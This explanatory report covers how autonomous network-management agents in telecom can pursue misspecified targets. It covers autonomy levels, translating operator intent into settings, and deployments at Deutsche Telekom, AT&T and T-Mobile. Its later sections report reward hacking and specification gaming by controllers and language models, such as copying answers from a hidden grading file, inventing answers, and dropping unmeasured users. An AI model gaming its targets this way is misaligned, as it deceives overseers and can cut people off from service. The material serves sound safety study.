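# Goal misspecification and cascading failure in autonomous network management agents

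## What is an autonomous network agent, and how much may it do today?

An autonomous network agent is a program that runs part of a telecommunications network with little or no human involvement. It is a kind of controller, which is any program that reads measurements from a network and changes its settings. Most controllers follow steps that an engineer wrote in advance, but an agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps. Since 2025, operators such as Deutsche Telekom have used agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on live networks.

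Engineers worry most about two problems with autonomous control, goal misspecification and cascading failure. Goal misspecification is a gap between the target a controller is given and the outcome its operator wants. For example, a controller set to keep average download speed high can meet that target while people at the edge of a cell lose their calls. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part adds load or errors to others. When a server that registers phones goes down, its phones all try to register with the remaining servers, which may then fail under the extra demand. A poor target can start a cascade by leading the controller to cause the first fault, which software can repeat at hundreds of sites within minutes.

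The stakes are high because many other services depend on these networks. People call ambulances and the police by phone. Card terminals and cash machines need a connection to authorise payments, and power companies, railways and hospitals use telecom links to monitor equipment and reach their staff. In its white paper *Networks that reason and act*, the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson calls the networks critical infrastructure and argues that operators cannot simply adopt generic AI agents for them.

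### The parts of a mobile network

Phones connect to the antennas and base stations of the radio access network, or RAN. Each base station covers one or more areas called cells. Fibre and microwave links, known as transport, connect the RAN to the core network, where a fairly small number of systems register devices, check that they belong to a customer and route their traffic.

Across these parts of the network, engineers also distinguish the control plane, the systems that decide where traffic goes, from the equipment that carries it. The distinction matters because a bad setting on one base station affects the people near it, whereas a bad setting in the core or the control plane can cut off customers across a whole country. Letting an agent change antennas therefore gives it much less power than letting it change the core.

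### One closed loop, step by step

Most network automation takes the form of a closed loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, analysing, deciding and acting in which no person has to take part. Load balancing between two cells is a simple example. Suppose cell A covers a busy shopping street and its neighbour, cell B, covers a quiet park. (The numbers that follow are only for illustration.)

Every phone in the area measures the strength of both signals and reports them. The base station hands a phone over from A to B when B's signal is stronger than A's by more than a set margin *m*:

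signal from B − signal from A > *m*

Say that *m* is 3 decibels in both directions. On a Saturday afternoon the cycle runs as follows.

1. **Measure.** The controller collects key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured quantities such as throughput or dropped calls. Here the one that counts is load: A is using 90% of its capacity and B 30%.
2. **Analyse.** It compares the figures with its target, which is to keep every cell under 80%. A is over the limit and B has room.
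3. **Decide.** It chooses to lower the margin from A to B by 4 decibels, to −1, and to raise the margin from B to A by the same amount, to 7, so that phones do not bounce straight back.
4. **Act.** It writes the new values to the base stations. Phones near the border between the cells now satisfy the condition and move to B.

At the next measurement, A might be at 75% and B at 45%, so the controller would leave the margins alone. If A were still too full, the controller would adjust them again. It only shifts the threshold that decides where phones connect, and doesn't send orders to individual phones.

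With the margin at −1, some phones now use B although A's signal is up to 1 decibel stronger. A slightly weaker signal is usually acceptable in exchange for a less crowded cell. But the target covers only load, so a controller that kept lowering the margin could push phones onto a signal too weak to hold a call and still meet its target.

### From fixed rules to language-model agents

Early network automation followed fixed rules and scripts, such as switching to a spare link when one fails or raising an alarm when a temperature passes a limit. Around 2010, 3GPP, the international body that writes the standards for mobile networks, standardised self-organising functions for the radio access network (RAN). These let a base station compile its own list of neighbours, balance load, correct badly set handover margins and help cover the gap when a nearby cell fails. The people who wrote each function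 decided its purpose and method in advance, and the operator tuned the parameters.

This kind of automation still does a lot of work. T-Mobile's Self-Organizing Network in the United States made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026).

The next step came with open RAN, a design that splits the base station into parts with standard interfaces so that an operator can mix suppliers. It also lets outside software run in the network. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two places where this software can run. One is a controller platform that hosts programs called xApps and works on a cycle of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The other works more slowly, sets policy for the first, and hosts programs called rApps. For example, an xApp might adjust handover thresholds,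 while an rApp revises the policy that the xApp follows.

Many experimental xApps use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest numerical score, or reward. The engineer does not have to write the rule for choosing actions. However, as He and colleagues point out, these learning controllers hold their objectives and constraints implicitly, in reward functions or training data, which makes the controllers difficult to audit and to keep safe when conditions change. They also tend to need retraining when traffic patterns shift, and they handle rare events poorly.

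A language-model agent reads a goal, writes a plan, calls software tools to carry it out, and revises the plan after checking the result. He et al. regard this as a layer of organisation on top of the older methods. A reinforcement-learning controller learns which action to take in one fixed task, while the agent chooses which controller to call and when, checks whether the proposed action stays within its limits, and reverses the steps if they turn out badly. If there is interference between cells, the agent in their design could cap the power of the cell causing it, then give more radio capacity to the affected customers, then change a handover threshold to spread the load.

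An agent's speed limits where it can be used in a network. In a design by He and colleagues, the language model works in the slow layer, where it plans over minutes, and conventional controllers make the fast radio decisions. Ericsson divides the work the same way, arguing that dedicated systems handle strict real-time work better. In a simulation of several cells, the design by He and colleagues used on average 8.83% fewer resources across three network slices, which are parts of a network reserved for particular kinds of service. The gain is modest, and a simulation is weak evidence of how the design would perform in a live network when conditions are bad.

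An agent extends software's reach over the network more than it improves efficiency. A load-balancing function can do harm only through the few settings its makers connected to it, whereas an agent can change any setting its tools expose, in an order nobody specified beforehand. Ericsson acknowledges that generative models can also respond differently to the same situation and sometimes invent facts, while a telecom network needs consistency.

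### The levels of autonomy

The industry compares this automation using a scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. The scale runs from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where the system does everything. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) set out the framework when most automation still worked only within a single piece of equipment, and called for closed loops spanning the network.

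The level depends on who performs five tasks, which *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News) describes as awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision about what to do, the execution of that decision, and the intent behind it. An intent is an operator's statement of what the network should achieve, without saying how. The division of labour below comes from Cisco's *Autonomous Networks for Service Providers White Paper* (2025) and matches 3GPP's table, which appears in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*.

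| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Cisco turns the table into a score by counting 1 for each task the system does alone and 0.5 for each shared task. The totals for the six levels are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 5. The largest jump is from level 3 to level 4, where people no longer take part in analysis or decision. TM Forum also calls that step a significant leap, from machines that assist human decisions under oversight to a network that manages itself.

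A badly chosen target also becomes more dangerous at level 4. Up to level 3, a person still shares in each decision and may notice that pursuing the target would lead to something foolish. At level 4, people help set the objective and the system works out how to meet it, which removes that check unless the operator deliberately adds it back.

Few operators have got that far across a whole network. TM Forum reported in March 2026 that most were between levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier (Fierce Network, *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*). Other surveys give both lower and higher estimates. An Accenture study, also cited by Fierce Network, found 79% of operators still at level 0 or 1. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators report that they are already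 at level 4, and 22% of executives expect to reach it within three years.

The disagreement arises partly because people are rating different things. An operator can hold a high level for one task in one part of its network and a low level everywhere else. According to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T at MWC*, AT&T constantly measures itself against TM Forum's scale, but its level depends on the part of the network, and older equipment holds some parts back. TM Forum also found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, and is revising it.

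Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analysed the task scores of 45 operators that used TM Forum's self-assessment tool between 2024 and 2026. Energy saving and service assurance (keeping services at their promised quality) averaged 3.9 out of 5, fault management 2.7, and network change management, which covers the whole process of adjusting equipment and configuration, 1.9. Operators rated themselves on tasks they chose to put forward, and none of them was based in North America. Even so, operators appear to have automated monitoring and tuning much further than changes to the network's configuration. Bain attributes the low score for change management to old support systems, multiple vendors and data that is not shared across organisational boundaries. Across all parts of the network, Bain places most operators at level 1 to 2.

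### What operators allow in late 2026

In practice, the most important difference between agents is whether they recommend changes or make them. An agent that recommends produces a diagnosis or a proposed fix, and a person decides whether to apply it. If the engineer notices that a proposal is wrong, the mistake only wastes some time. When an agent changes the live network directly, the first sign of a mistake may be a drop in service. Many deployments combine the two approaches by letting the agent take certain listed actions alone and requiring it to pass the rest to a person. In Ericsson's design for fixing RAN faults, for example, the operator's policy determines which steps in a repair plan the software carries out and which go to staff.

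Deutsche Telekom has publicly gone furthest in using agents that take action. Its RAN Guardian, built with Google's Gemini 2.5 model, prepares the mobile network for large crowds. Deutsche Telekom's Anne Geelen describes a chain of three agents. The first searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors them during the event and recommends measures. The third carries out those measures, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and records what happened.

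According to Geelen, in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, RAN Guardian went live in Germany in November 2025 and triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the carnival season of February 2026, it identified about 130 large events and parades served by 611 mobile sites. It checked all the sites in advance and adjusted only the five that reached peak load. The language-model agents therefore change little of what they monitor, and they make those changes at or near the antennas. T-Mobile's older self-organising system made some 300 times as many adjustments in a single storm as RAN Guardian made in its first month.

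Deutsche Telekom is now extending the approach beyond the RAN. Early in 2026 it announced MINDR, a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults across the RAN, transport and core, with the first production releases due later in the year. Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that by October the company was describing a move from separate uses of automation towards an increasingly autonomous network in which people still approve critical changes. Keeping human approval makes sense because a mistake in the core, unlike one at a carnival parade, is not limited to one neighbourhood for an evening.

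AT&T keeps its agents closer to recommending actions than to taking them on their own. *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business* (Markus, 2025) gives the example of a network alert. One agent locates the problem, checks recent changes and known issues, and opens a repair ticket. Another proposes a solution and writes the code for it while an engineer supervises. A third summarises the incident. The company logs every action and restricts each agent's access by role. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that it will take years before AI can run the network entirely on its own, because people still have to step in when a failure is complicated. According to EconoTimes' account of the interview, Legg also saw risks from other companies' software and AI agents reaching beyond AT&T's own systems.

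T-Mobile allows more automatic action, within a narrow range. When a cell site fails, its AutoPilot capability, which the company is extending nationwide, works out how surrounding sites should adjust to limit the loss of coverage while engineers repair the fault. T-Mobile also adjusts capacity automatically for big crowds. *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026) reports that it made more than 11,000 such changes across 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, told Reuters that the company was spending more on monitoring and response and was working with vendors on security gaps.

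Other operators are still experimenting. Telefónica Deutschland has completed a proof of concept with Blue Planet, a software business of the equipment maker Ciena, to test whether agents can draw up complicated products such as 5G slices, as Telecompaper reported in *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*.

Vendors agree that the operator must decide what an agent may do. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Nokia's Oguz Sunay argues that agents should be authorised for specific actions, under a governance layer that stops local automation from overriding the wider purpose of a service. Sunay would reserve human judgement for policy and approval rather than routine decisions. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson wants operators to keep authority over any action on the network, wherever the model runs. Samsung's Arjun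 Nanjundappa gives the most concrete example, in which an agent might have permission to modify one particular slice or restart one software function, so that a bad repair does not spread.

Vendors have an interest in how much an agent may do, since the party that sets its permissions is also more likely to be held responsible for an outage. When Fierce Network asked Nokia and Ericsson who would be liable if an AI system's change took down a service, both replied that it would depend on the design of the deployment, the contracts, the agent's authority, the applicable law and the facts of the incident.

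## How does an operator's intent become a target that software can pursue?

An agent changes a network to pursue a target that began as something an operator wanted. People and software, including language models, translate that intent into base station settings in several steps. Each step can lose part of what the operator meant.

### Intents, policies and configurations

*Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) uses "intent" in the sense introduced earlier, a goal stated without specifying how to achieve it. The document records the consensus of a research group and is not a binding standard. For mobile networks, 3GPP's *Definitions of terms, symbols and abbreviations* also includes requirements and constraints in an intent.

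A policy is a rule that ties an action to a condition, and a configuration is the set of values stored in the equipment. In the earlier load-balancing example, "no cell should be overloaded" is an intent, "when a cell passes 80%, lower its handover margin" is a policy, and a margin of −1 decibel is part of a configuration. An engineer who writes a policy chooses the action and can check it for faults before it runs. With an intent, the software chooses the action, so at first the engineer can inspect only the goal.

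Software needs that goal in a fixed format. ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026), the European edition of 3GPP's specification, breaks an intent into expectations. Each expectation has an object, such as the cells in an area, one or more targets, and contexts, which are the conditions under which the targets apply. A target has three parts:

target = [name, condition, value], for example [user throughput, greater than, 2 Mbps]

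Contexts have the same three parts as targets, so the two can be confused. In ETSI's example, an operator wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when the load is above 50%. If nobody marks the load figure as a context, the software could read it as a second target and try to keep the load above 50%.

TM Forum has its own vocabulary for intents. *Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues at Ericsson, 2026) describes it as 15 modules that let a program combine requirements with "all of" or "any of" and attach limits such as "at least" to measured quantities. The paper adds that it is easy to make mistakes when composing intents this way.

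### One intent, from words to settings

Suppose an operator types: "Keep the stadium's video calls smooth tonight, and save power where you can." (The figures that follow are only for illustration.)

The sentence already leaves a good deal out. The operator also wants emergency calls to connect and the surrounding streets to keep their service, but takes both for granted. "Tonight" has no end time and "smooth" has no unit. Clemm and colleagues expect intents to begin this vaguely, and want the system to ask the user about anything it cannot work out. A system that doesn't ask has to fill the gaps itself, perhaps like this:

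- **Object:** the 20 cells inside the stadium
- **Period:** 18:00 to 22:00 today
- **Target 1:** average download speed per phone, at least 10 Mbps
- **Target 2:** energy use, at most 95% of a normal evening's

Every line is well formed and a controller could act on it, but the list of cells leaves out the railway station, where thousands of people will make calls on their way home. The period also ends too early if the match goes to extra time. ETSI's format can handle both problems because it allows one-off periods for events and separate time windows for separate areas, but someone has to know to include the station.

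The first target also uses an average where the operator would have wanted a minimum. If 900 phones get 12 Mbps and 100 phones get 1 Mbps, then

average = (900 × 12 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 10.9 Mbps

This meets the target, although one phone in ten is too slow for a good video call. ETSI also lists the percentage of phones below 5 Mbps, a measure that would expose the problem.

Averaging over time can hide problems in the same way. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns control programs to intents and judges each KPI by its mean over a time window. One example target is a delay below 400 milliseconds for augmented reality. Nine readings of 300 milliseconds and one of 1,200 have a mean of 390, so they would pass. Using the mean prevents a single noisy reading from triggering a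 change, but it also hides a delay long enough to freeze the picture.

Even a guaranteed download speed might not keep video calls smooth, because a call also uploads data and stutters when packets arrive unevenly. ETSI acknowledges that it is hard to predict how energy saving will affect users, so it lets the operator set a target for service experience alongside the one for energy. But its examples of service experience, throughput and latency, are measurements of the network, and they are sometimes poor proxies for what people see on their screens.

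Then there is the question of which wish comes first. "Where you can" suggests that calls matter more than power, but the structured version has two targets and no ranking. ETSI lets operators put targets in order, give them explicit priorities, or supply a utility function, which is a formula that scores each possible outcome. Say the software can choose between option A, which saves 20% of the power and gives 94% of phones good service, and option B, which saves 5% and gives 99% good service. A simple utility function would be

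U = *w* × (share of phones with good service) + (1 − *w*) × (share of power saved)

Option A scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.57 to 0.52), but option B scores higher when *w* is 0.9 (0.896 to 0.866). The operator's sentence doesn't give a value for *w*, so translating it into a target means deciding how much call quality to give up for the saving.

The software then has to turn these targets into settings. He et al., whose design pairs a slow planner with faster controllers, warn that splitting decisions between timescales can make local reactions conflict with the overall objective. For example, during a tense spell of play, when few people use their phones, a fast controller might switch off capacity that the plan requires at half-time. ETSI lets suppliers choose how to fulfil an intent, but it wants operators to be able to find out which base stations the software changed.

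Several companies may also share the work. ETSI describes a chain in which a customer's intent becomes a service provider's intent and then a network operator's intent, and the equipment supplier's system carries out the operator's intent. Ericsson points out that agents exchanging an intent must interpret it the same way as well as use the same words, and recommends formally defined languages over open-ended conversation.

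Finally, the software measures the network and reports whether the network has met the intent. ETSI defines several states for this report, including "fulfilled" and "degraded", which means that the network used to meet the intent but no longer does. But the software compares its readings with the structured targets, not the operator's sentence. In the stadium, it would find an average of 10.9 Mbps and report that target as met while 100 callers struggle. The check therefore misses any mistake in the targets, and a controller that optimises hard for a flawed target can make the results worse.

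### Intent drift

A correct translation can stop working later. Clemm and colleagues call it intent drift when a network meets its intent at first but gradually stops doing so, for instance because routine management changes have side effects. Suppose the operator keeps a standing intent for every home match, and a technician retunes a nearby site and causes interference. Speeds in the stadium fall below the target, and the software can detect and correct this without involving anyone.

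An outdated target is harder to notice. If video apps move to a higher resolution, 10 Mbps may no longer be enough for a smooth call, yet every reading still meets the target. Clemm and colleagues describe a second, outer loop for such cases, in which people review the results and revise the intent. The automatic loop cannot do this because its readings show no problem.

Relative targets can drift as well. A sample intent in RFC 9315 allows the software to trade away service quality unless that quality has deteriorated by 20% or more from its historical mean. If the software keeps recalculating the mean from recent data, a slow decline also lowers the mean and may never reach the 20% limit.

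### How accurately language models translate

Researchers have begun to measure these errors, often with small models that an operator could run on its own hardware. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models received requests about where to run a service in a six-computer cluster and had to turn them into service-level objectives, which are single measurable requirements such as "at least 4 processor cores". Of the 716 requests, 521 were valid, and the other 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or impossible to support.

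The best combination of model and prompt got 87.9% of the valid requests exactly right. Models did much better with values stated in the request than with values they had to look up. The four models from the two best families scored 0.92 to 1.00 for stated values and 0.69 to 0.74 for looked-up ones, on a scale where 1 means no missing or surplus requirements. In one case, the request was for the computer with the lowest memory use. The model picked the right machine but wrote down its storage use, 18%, instead of its memory use, 34.27%.

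The best setup rejected 191 of the 195 invalid requests, but across all models and prompts, 3,351 of 7,800 answers to such requests contained objectives anyway. Most often the model kept one part of the request it could use and silently dropped the rest. Ahmed and colleagues then rewrote the requests the way busy people write, with background chatter, reordered constraints or typos. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of the 16 setups tested, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Operators' staff are likely to write more like this than like a test set, so the original scores are probably too optimistic.

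Results also depend heavily on how researchers count errors. *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026) scores each field of an intent separately. If an intent has five fields and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole intent right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Scores based on word overlap are less informative still. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives the example of two switch commands that differ by one character. One allows ten device addresses on a port and the other allows one, yet their overlap score is 0.933 out of 1. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) uses this kind of score to evaluate translation, but reports its fine-tuned model's result as 0.86 in one place and 0.67 in another, so its translation results deserve little weight.

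Alsamarneh and Alhussein trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on commands for one type of Juniper switch and tested it on 198 requests, counting only exact matches as correct. It produced the right command 20% of the time from the request alone, 21% when it also had the missing values, and 67% when it had a template of the command instead. They deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous and accepted only one answer to each, so a model like this would do better on everyday requests.

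Martins and colleagues tested six versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on requests for services such as cloud gaming. Each model had to write a valid TM Forum intent and match it to a service in a catalogue. Larger models made fewer mistakes. On ordinary free-text requests, the models succeeded 90% of the time on average. Four of the six succeeded every time, while the smallest GPT-4.1 succeeded 52% of the time. The system also rejected every request for a performance level that no service could deliver.

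The average was 87% when the request mentioned a quantity missing from the catalogue, such as frame rate, up from 61% before the prompt included a list of the available quantities. When "ultra-low latency" appeared next to "frame rate", GPT-5 still sometimes left out both, which produced a valid and achievable intent without the low delay the customer had asked for. The catalogue in this test was far smaller than a real operator's.

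None of these tests involved a request like the stadium's on a live radio network. The models were also smaller or older than the best ones available in late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would fail. Better models should misread fewer numbers, but they cannot recover a priority or an end time that the operator never gave.

### Which errors a check can catch

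Software can check a translation before anything reaches the network. A syntax check finds malformed commands, and *TIO-SHACL* (2026) provides similar structural checks that can detect a missing field in a TM Forum intent. Martins and colleagues add a feasibility check that compares each requirement with what the catalogue offers.

Formal verification goes further by using a mathematical description of the network to test whether a configuration satisfies a stated property, for example that guest traffic can never reach the payment system. It can prove that the settings meet a written requirement, but not that the requirement is what the operator wanted. If a model writes 1 Mbps into the structured intent when the operator asked for 10 Mbps, settings that deliver 1 Mbps will pass verification.

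| Error | Stadium example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed field | A speed target with no unit | Syntax or structure check |
| Impossible target | A delay shorter than any available service can offer | Feasibility check |
| Settings that break a written rule | Guests' traffic can reach the ticket payment system | Formal verification |
| Valid but wrong value | 1 Mbps instead of 10 | Comparison with the original request |
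| Wrong scope or period | No cells at the railway station | Review by someone who knows the event |
| Unstated priority | No ranking of calls and power | A question to the operator |

Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, studied requests that don't specify the priority of rules that filter or route traffic. When a new rule overlaps with an old one, the outcome depends on which takes precedence, and a language model cannot infer that from the request. In a large cloud network, they found rule lists with hundreds of overlaps. Their prototype asks the user which rule should take precedence, writes the configuration and then verifies it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise recommends asking a small set of fixed questions and storing the answers with the intent before generating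 any changes.

Using a language model as the checker is risky. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models missed 35% to 48% of requests that would violate an existing security policy. The models could reason about the rules but could not reliably find the relevant facts about the network's layout and user groups. Making the models look up those facts before deciding cut the miss rate by more than 30 percentage points on the researchers' synthetic benchmark.

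A translation model's own uncertainty offers another warning sign. Alsamarneh and Alhussein had their model translate each request up to 30 times and measured how much the answers varied:

U = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *K*

Here *K* is the number of attempts and *p* is the share of attempts that produced a particular configuration. U is 0 when all the configurations are identical and 1 when they all differ. The score helped pick out the riskier translations, which an operator could send to an engineer. But when the model had little context, its confidence matched its accuracy poorly. A model that makes the same mistake in all 30 attempts also gets a U of 0.

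## What does a controller do when its target is wrong?

Many controllers optimise, meaning they search the settings they can change for the combination that scores best against the target. Anything the target leaves out has no effect on the score, so the controller will sacrifice it for even a small gain in score. Such omissions can come from a bad translation of the operator's intent, but even a target that an engineer wrote carefully can have them.

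### Ten cells and ten people

In an invented example, ten cells cover a rural district at night. Each cell draws 1 kW, and the district's 1,000 users get 20 Mbps each. Most users can reach at least two cells, but ten people in one valley can reach only one, and no other operator's network covers them. The operator sets the controller to minimize power use while keeping mean throughput above 19 Mbps.

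If the controller switches off the valley's cell, power falls from 10 kW to 9 kW, a saving of 10%. The cell's other users move to neighbouring cells, which have room for them at this hour, so

mean = (990 × 20 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 19.8 Mbps

The controller has comfortably met its target, but ten people can no longer call an ambulance. It could disconnect 49 people and still meet the target, because the mean would be 19.02. If the network averages only over connected phones, the calculation excludes the ten disconnected phones and the mean stays at 20.

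The operator could add a floor, such as a rule that every user must get at least 1 Mbps. The valley's cell then has to stay on, and the controller must look for savings where cells overlap. Another option is to subtract a penalty for each person who loses service:

score = kilowatts saved − *w* × people disconnected

| Rule | Score with the cell on | Score with the cell off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
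| Mean above 19 Mbps | 0 | 1 | Off |
| Mean above 19 Mbps, and at least 1 Mbps for every user | 0 | Not allowed | On |
| Penalty with *w* = 0.05 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Off |
| Penalty with *w* = 0.2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | On |

The controller switches off a cell whenever the power saving is larger than the penalty, which is *w* times the number of people who would lose service. With *w* at 0.2 the valley keeps its cell, but a hamlet of four people would lose theirs, because the saving of 1 exceeds the penalty of 0.8. To protect a single person, *w* has to exceed 1, or 3 if the site draws 3 kW.

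Researchers use both methods. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving in Multi-Cell Massive MIMO Systems* (2024) gives service quality a weight of 4 and power a weight of 1. *Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Energy-Efficient Base Station Cell Switching* (2023) tests a learning controller whose reward uses the minimum throughput instead of the mean. One version of its setup always keeps the first cell on.

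A floor limits energy savings. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) estimates that each 5G cell saves 133 watt-hours for every 15 minutes it is off, and finds larger savings when throughput requirements are lower and outage rules are looser. An operator under pressure to cut its energy bill therefore has a reason to relax the floor. The controller also has to work out who depends on a cell before switching it off, because a phone without coverage can't report the problem.

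### When is a target hackable?

Switching off the valley's cell is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated target in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. They compare a proxy reward, which the controller optimises, with the true reward, which reflects what people want. A policy here means the controller's complete rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

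*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. In the valley, π leaves the cell on and π′ switches it off.

Leaving something out of a reward isn't always harmful. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic and bedroom, no change that raises the robot's score can make the owner worse off. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. An omission is safe, roughly, when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. A reward that counts power use but leaves out access to emergency calls is far from meeting this condition, because that access matters far more than a kilowatt.

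Their main theorem covers a controller that can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random. Such a controller can hack every proxy except those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If the list of policies is finite, at least one proxy outside these two groups is always unhackable, but an engineer's chosen target may not be one. This favours giving a network controller a short list of permitted actions.

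Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A target is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and even if the controller would never find the worse policy. They stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking and that, as of 2022, developers could usually avoid hacking with some care. Experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

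### Evidence from simulations and language models

In an early set of experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained controllers on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). In one simulation, a controller drove some of the cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted a short average journey time but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway could go faster, but the people stuck on the slip road increased the average journey time. As in the valley, the average speed hid a severe loss for a small group.

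Optimising the flawed reward lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the drop came suddenly as the controllers grew larger, so tests on a smaller controller would have given little warning. In most cases, the flawed and true rewards rose and fell together across trial runs. A KPI that has tracked good service in the past may therefore still be an unsafe target.

Researchers have since found similar behaviour in language models, often calling it specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight test settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files was empty, and the model gamed the test if it invented an answer instead of reporting the problem. In a sales task, the model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a customer-service task,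 it could protect its rating by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. They also compared four pairs of open models, each pair made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. On average, it roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others.

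*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching a log file. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a hidden file meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks only 0.6% of the time. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

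A third test, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), found much higher rates when seven agents were asked to build prediction models. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could score well with a model that looked up earlier data on each entity instead of learning to predict, but that model would fail on new entities. Across all tasks, judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was still 54.0% in the half of the runs whose instructions explicitly ruled out such shortcuts. In the other half, the instructions were simply to raise the score, so those agents arguably did as they were told.

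These percentages don't combine into a general rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, argues that copying leaked answers, tampering with a test and neglecting unmeasured quality are separate mechanisms that researchers should not pool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% in Thaman's test and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 69.4% in Prasad and colleagues' test, but most of that difference probably comes from the tasks. All three studies used models older than the best available in late 2026, and none involved running a network. Still, the studies make it plausible that an agent told to reduce the number of open alarms, for example, would sometimes close alarms without repairing anything.

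### What researchers have seen in networks

Few studies clearly report a network controller exploiting a gap in its reward. The research does contain many rewards with such gaps, along with warnings about them and fixes made in advance.

In energy saving, the reward closest to the valley example comes from *PPO-EPO* (2025), which describes a learning controller for open RAN. The reward measures how switching off a cell affects performance by the relative change in average throughput. In the valley, that change would be (19.8 − 20) / 20, a loss of only 1%. This formula could therefore also miss users who lose service, but that doesn't show that the controller ever left anyone without it.

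Research on cell switching has similar gaps. According to *Propagation and Rate-Aware Cell Switching Optimization in HAPS-Assisted Wireless Networks* (2026), researchers have mostly treated cell switching as a problem of minimising power use. In the conventional version it presents, the only limit is that the larger stations taking over the traffic must not be overloaded. Its own versions also count users left unconnected. In *QoS-Aware Energy Optimization via Cell Switching in Heterogeneous Networks*, Salamatmoghadasi, Mehrabian and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work based switching decisions mainly on traffic load. They add a minimum signal strength for users who must move to another cell.

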